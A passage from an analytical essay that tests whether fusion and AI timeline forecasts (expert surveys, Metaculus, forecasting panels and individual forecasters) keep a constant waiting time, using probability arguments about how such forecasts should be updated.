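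Turchi (2022), drawing on 60 years in the field, recalls a different pattern in *Fusion power's future*, in which the promised wait kept matching the age of the research programmes. After one decade of research, people promised a reactor in another decade, and after two decades they promised it in another two. That is a date slip of 2, and the promised wait is exactly the median that Gott's rule would give, so a forecaster could reach Turchi's update to the joke by a respectable argument. But the pattern doesn't match the published estimates. The programmes began in the 1950s, so they were around 70 years old by 2022, when the curve put the first plant 17.8 years away.

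Funding is another innocent explanation for a constant waiting time. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) describes an American fusion plan that tied the wait to the annual budget. The wait was 11 years at about $9 billion a year, 14 at $4.5 billion and 26 at $3 billion, while $1.2 billion a year was expected to produce no result. Someone who accepted the plan could say "26 years from when the money arrives" every year for decades without contradiction. But an unconditional forecast has to allow for the chance that the money won't come, or the forecaster will have to keep moving the date back.

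Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion company, says in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* (2026) that the optimistic dates assumed adequate funding, which governments never provided. He has an obvious interest in this explanation. But the American plan stated its conditions in advance, which makes the explanation more credible than one invented after a date has passed.

Fusion companies' own forecasts seem the most likely to have a motive behind them. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, lists several that failed. Helion said it would reach scientific breakeven, where the reaction gives out as much energy as it takes in, by 2017. Tri Alpha promised a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and in 2014 Lockheed promised a small prototype within five years. These waits are much shorter than most in the published literature,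 as we would expect if companies need to attract investors. But Manheimer is a critic who chose failed promises, and short forecasts come due first, so they are overrepresented among known failures, as with the old AI predictions.

More recent disagreements follow the same pattern. Takeda and colleagues report that three in four fusion companies expected to generate power during the 2030s. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), updated in January 2026, disputes publicity suggesting that commercial fusion could arrive within 10 to 20 years. The companies have more to gain from an early date, but they may also know more about their own machines, so we can't tell from this disagreement who is right.

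Takeda also has a stake. He told Gizmodo that he had co-founded a fusion engineering company, and his review found that expectations were improving. This is a reason to check the review, which lists every quotation it used. Readers can see the problems with the 1989 remark and the jokes from that list, regardless of his motives.

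## Applying the tests to surveys and forecasts from 2012 to 2026

Repeated surveys allow a cleaner test of the claim than collections of old predictions do.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) hoped to start such a series with a repeatable questionnaire. They had noticed that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when one asks. In late 2012 and early 2013 they polled four groups about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median date for an even chance was 2040, about 27 years away, which fitted the pattern quite well.

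Toby Walsh returned to the question in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), partly to see whether experts now expected such machines sooner. AI Impacts has run four surveys asking a harder question, when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey and compares it with those of 2016 and 2022. The results of the December 2024 survey came out only in September 2026, and its figures here are from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

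| Survey | Median date | Waiting time | Date slip per year since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 | 27 years | |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | not comparable |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | −0.2 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | −13 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | about −4 |

In December 2024, the researchers gave 2042 as the date. A constant wait of 45 years would have put it at 2069, and a fixed date would have kept it at 2061. The date in the AI Impacts series therefore stayed nearly fixed until 2022 and then quickly moved earlier.

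Differences of a year or two in the table mean little. AI Impacts first published the 2022 median as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. For 2016, Grace and colleagues give a wait of 45 years, which implies 2061, but use 2057 when comparing their result with Walsh's. *Forecasting AI Progress* reanalysed the same answers and got 2058. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that such differences can enter when analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers and when they combine the curves, because both steps involve judgement. Depending on the figures used, the slip from 2016 to 2022 is between about −0.3 and 0.5, well short of the 1 that a constant wait requires.

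### Who answered

The jump from 2040 to 2061 between the first two rows, a slip of about six years per year, probably reflects differences in the respondents and the question more than any change of mind. The later definition is stricter. Walsh points out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from their list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, while 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. The median was 2040 for the conference-goers and 2050 for the most-cited authors. Grace and colleagues report that in Walsh's own survey the median was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

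Older polls in Müller and Bostrom's review show how much this can matter. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, four in five voters thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave machines an even chance of passing a Turing test by 2040. The technology did not change enough between 2006 and 2009 to explain that gap.

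The AI Impacts surveys are better matched, but not perfectly. The first two surveyed authors at two machine learning conferences. The third added four more venues, which Grace and colleagues found had no notable effect on opinion. Portfolio reports that the leading AI companies publish less at these venues than they used to, so the same recruitment rule probably underrepresented their researchers in the 2024 survey.

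Asking the same people again avoids this problem. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* recontacted the 2016 respondents and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. Their median forecast moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years, or about four years later for each year that passed, so their wait grew from 46 years to 57. New respondents, who answered a somewhat easier question, gave 2060, almost the same as the reanalysed 2016 figure. With only 49 people, the move to 2076 could easily be chance, but a stable average across two samples doesn't show that individual respondents kept the same forecast.

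### A year or a probability, tasks or occupations

The AI Impacts surveys show the same wording effect as the 2019 survey. Half of the respondents name the years by which they think the milestone has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of happening, and the other half give the chance that it will happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

In 2023 the median wait was 17 years among people who named years and 34 among people who gave probabilities. The published 24 years comes from giving both formats equal weight. Of the two medians, only the first would have given a critic another case of "about twenty years". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted, put the effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

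This effect changes the length of the wait but can't explain why it fell, because the organisers combined the two formats in every survey. Even the 34-year wait from one half of the 2023 survey was shorter than the wait from both halves combined in 2022.

Whether the question asks about tasks or occupations makes a much larger difference. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

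| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecast dates for tasks and occupations are so far apart. The difference may arise because only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents also consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, before they consider all occupations, and these examples may make them more cautious. They may also be thinking of when employers will adopt the machines, although the question tells them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make that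 mistake in their review, which describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecasts from the two questions even moved in opposite directions. The date for all tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 26 years later, or more than four years for each year that passed. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier, which makes the recent fall in waiting times more credible than any of the dates themselves.

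The survey also asked about narrower tasks, and those answers moved much less. Of 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, respondents brought 21 forward and pushed 11 back, and the average date came forward by one year. The date for AI to do all tasks came forward by 13 years. This suggests that respondents didn't derive their forecast for all tasks from their forecasts for individual ones, although distant dates also have more room to move. They did have good reason to revise their forecasts. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that in 2022 the researchers didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but that it could arguably do so in 2023.

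### Metaculus and a standing panel

The harder of the two Metaculus questions, about the first "general AI system", has had written criteria throughout, while its forecasters have revised their dates. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast in 2020 was 50 years away, or about 2070. In February 2026 the forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033. Both dates were two years later than a year before.

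| Forecast | Median date | Waiting time | Date slip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 50 years | |
| Early 2025 | 2031 | 6 years | about −8 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 years | 2 |

This is neither a constant wait nor a fixed date, though the last two rows alone show the date receding. 80,000 Hours describes faults in the definition. It includes robotics, so AI that meets it may arrive later than AI that can do remote office work. But it doesn't test for long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could also meet it without being able to do most people's jobs.

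Even when a platform keeps its criteria fixed, the people forecasting on it can change. In 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters, people with strong records on political questions, gave the same event a 25 per cent chance by about 2047. In 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting team with more interest in AI, gave it about 28 per cent by 2030. If a platform's forecasters gradually shifted from the first kind to the second, its date could move nearly two decades earlier without anyone changing their mind.

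The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of this by running a standing panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert date was 2050 and the median superforecaster date was 2047. Both dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance.

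Together, the two expert figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), so the unconditional median is later than 2050. The condition also means that forecasters can't give the same waiting time forever, because a date that must fall before 2100 can't be 24 years away in 2080.

The panel's 24-year wait equals the one in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but this does not show that experts' expected wait for human-level AI stayed the same over those three years. The panels, the definitions and the condition all differ, and AI Impacts' own respondents had already moved to 18 years.

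The panel's experts may be too cautious about the near future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one quarter's problems. If experts keep erring in this direction, they can predict that they will later move their forecasts to earlier dates, and by the rule about predictable updating they should move them part of the way now. How far is unclear, because doing well on a programming benchmark requires much less than doing every office job.

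### Could they have kept giving the same answer?

If a forecaster's median wait is always M years, they must give a chance of 1 − 2^(−k/M) that human-level AI arrives within the next k years, except in the special case of a regular cycle. Several of these sources give an early percentile as well as a median, so we can compare the near-term chance they gave with the one this formula requires.

| Forecast | Early date | Chance given | Chance needed to repeat the median wait |
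|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2013 | 2022 | 10% | 21% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2025 | 10% | 13% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2029 | 10% | 12% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2027 | 10% | 11% |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | 2029 | 25% | 26% |

Apart from the first row, the figures are very close. On this test, the AI researchers of 2016 could have said "45 years" every year with hardly any inconsistency. If they had learned only that machines hadn't yet reached the standard, their date would have moved to the later 2060s by December 2024. Instead, it came forward to 2042, and the waiting time fell by more than half, even though these forecasts were the best suited to a constant waiting time.

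The average forecast closely matches a constant yearly chance of AI arriving, but each researcher's own forecast need not. AI Impacts averages the curves of people who disagree widely, some expecting the milestone within a few years and others in a century or more. The average therefore has a substantial chance early on and a long tail, even if no single researcher's curve has both. A researcher who was sure of a date around 2061 would fail the test, and so would many others whose answers went into the average.

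The Metaculus median date slipped by two years in one year. A forecaster with those beliefs should expect the date to move about a year later if a year passes without general AI and nothing else happens. Only the other year of the slip needs an explanation, such as slower progress in 2025 than people had hoped for.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave the near future too little probability for their median wait to stay constant as years passed without human-level AI. Their 90 per cent date was also too early for a constant wait. A constant median of 27 years would put that date 90 years away, but they put it 62 years away, in 2075. Suppose one person held the group's three median answers, 2022, 2040 and 2075, and by the end of 2024 had learned only that AI hadn't arrived. Using a smooth curve through those points, the person's even-chance date would move only to about 2045, leaving a wait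 of about 20 years, down from 27.

This imaginary person would have said "27 years" in 2013 and "20 years" in 2024 just by following the rules of probability. The calculation leaves out people who answered "never", as Müller and Bostrom's medians do. Only 4 per cent chose "never" for the 50 per cent date, but 16.5 per cent chose it for the 90 per cent date, so the true curve has a longer tail and the wait would have shrunk somewhat less. AI Impacts' curves can't represent "never", because the type of curve it fits eventually reaches 100 per cent.

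### People who forecast more than once

Following the same person's forecasts over time avoids the problem of changing respondents. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has published its authors' past median forecasts. The table shows some of those for Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, with waiting times rounded to the nearest half-year.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | His wait | Lifland's median | His wait |
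|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 8 years | 2060 | 39 years |
| 2022 | 2027 | 4½ years | 2050 | 28 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 3½ years | 2038 | 14½ years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 years | 2031 | 6 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 years | January 2035 | 9 years |

Neither man's forecast keeps a constant wait. Kokotajlo kept to 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, a slip of 0, and then pushed his date back by more than three years in twelve months. Newspapers made this look stranger than it was. Some compared the 2027 in the scenario's title, which had been the authors' most likely single year, with later medians. Others attributed model results to Kokotajlo that were based on Lifland's assumptions.

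Lifland is also unusually frank about why his forecast changed. In 2022 he moved it to 2050 because he had badly underestimated progress on two AI tests. He has forgotten exactly why he moved it from 2050 to 2038 by January 2024. His next move, to 2035, came at least partly from spending time with people who expected AI soon. He may have learned from what they knew or may have conformed to their views, and we can't tell which from the date alone.

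In 2026 both men reversed direction again and moved their forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, which is an earlier milestone than the one in the table. Most of the reasons for the change were measurements by METR, a research group that tracks the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. But Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. That revision is much closer than the METR measurements to the adjustable judgement that critics of the biological-anchors forecast complained about.

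By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and its forecast dates became only slightly earlier. New reasons that lead to nearly the same answer can be a warning sign, but in this case the answer soon changed.

On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, their milestone for AGI, would arrive before 2028. The middle of that range, 50 per cent, puts the median at the end of 2027, three years before Kokotajlo's January date and seven before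 Lifland's. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause by the companies would justify a later date.

### Three moves in the same direction

Such reversals don't prove that the forecasts are worthless, nor does a run of revisions in one direction prove that the forecaster should have moved further at the start. The AI Impacts date has moved only three times, and if each revision is equally likely to go either way, all three will go the same way one time in four.

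Revisions to earlier and later dates needn't be equally likely either. In August, even the most aggressive of AI Futures' model forecasts gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up the group inferred from METR's report. If a forecaster with those odds would bring their mean date forward by three years on seeing the speed-up, they would need to move it back by only about six weeks on not seeing it to be coherent. Their date would usually move slightly later and occasionally jump much earlier.

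Kokotajlo's record shows some sign of slow updating. Since 2018 he has revised his dates at least ten times: four times earlier, then three times later, then three times earlier. The direction changed only twice, so each revision tended to go the same way as the last. If both directions had been equally likely every time, two or fewer reversals would occur about one time in eleven. This is only weak evidence, because the 2026 revisions concern different milestones and the move to later dates in 2025 was partly the normal effect of time passing.

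The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says he thinks many of the November revisions corrected a failure to update months earlier, when the AI companies were already describing the pace of their own work. He may be right that the evidence was there. But underrating a possibility is a different fault from incoherence, and the August figure of less than 4 per cent suggests that the forecasters really were surprised. Their December 2025 model, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), had moved the forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, largely because they had come to expect less speed-up from AI before that point. METR's report was evidence against that specific prediction.

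The report is hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. METR's own estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from this and other data using several methods and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of these depend on data from one company. Thezvi puts the chance that the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

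FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* widens the comparison to 15 forecasters and groups who have given at least two dates. Most moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier, while several others moved theirs later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. These forecasters follow the same model releases and read one another, so when they revise in the same direction, it is closer to one revision than to fifteen. The tracker also rounds forecasts to four dates and treats similar definitions as the same.

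Its author adds that he feels he knows which way he will revise next, and that this should count as a reason to revise now. He is right about his own forecast, but this doesn't show that other forecasters made a mistake, because a pattern that is obvious on a finished chart may not have been predictable to anyone at the time.

### Passing through twenty years

The December 2024 survey gave a wait of 18 years, back inside the 15-to-25-year range of the old complaint. A wait that falls from 45 years towards zero has to pass through that range. Metaculus's forecast passed through it without stopping between 2020 and 2025, as did Lifland's between 2022 and 2024 and Kokotajlo's, which fell from 30 years to 10 within 2020.

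Definitions can also put a group's answers on either side of the range. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. Asked about AI that could match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, 22 per cent said it already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. The median answer was three to five years. A respondent who thinks the event has already happened has no waiting time to report, but may still expect machines to take decades to do every task more cheaply than people.

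Forecasts of very short waits are quick to test. Someone who in November 2026 gives human-level AI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027 is forecasting a median wait of about fourteen months. If they keep giving that figure and human-level AI has not arrived after five years, their forecasts will have implied only a 5 per cent chance of that outcome. A forecaster who always says "twenty years" would take 86 years to reach the same point.

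The test for the AI Impacts series is whether the wait, now about 18 years, stays there. Another survey soon after the last wouldn't settle this, because the dates implied by a constant wait and a fixed date move apart by only one year each year, and the choice of method alone can shift a median by three or four years. In December 2030, the median forecast would still be 2042, about 12 years away, if the date stayed fixed, but 2048 if the wait stayed at 18 years.
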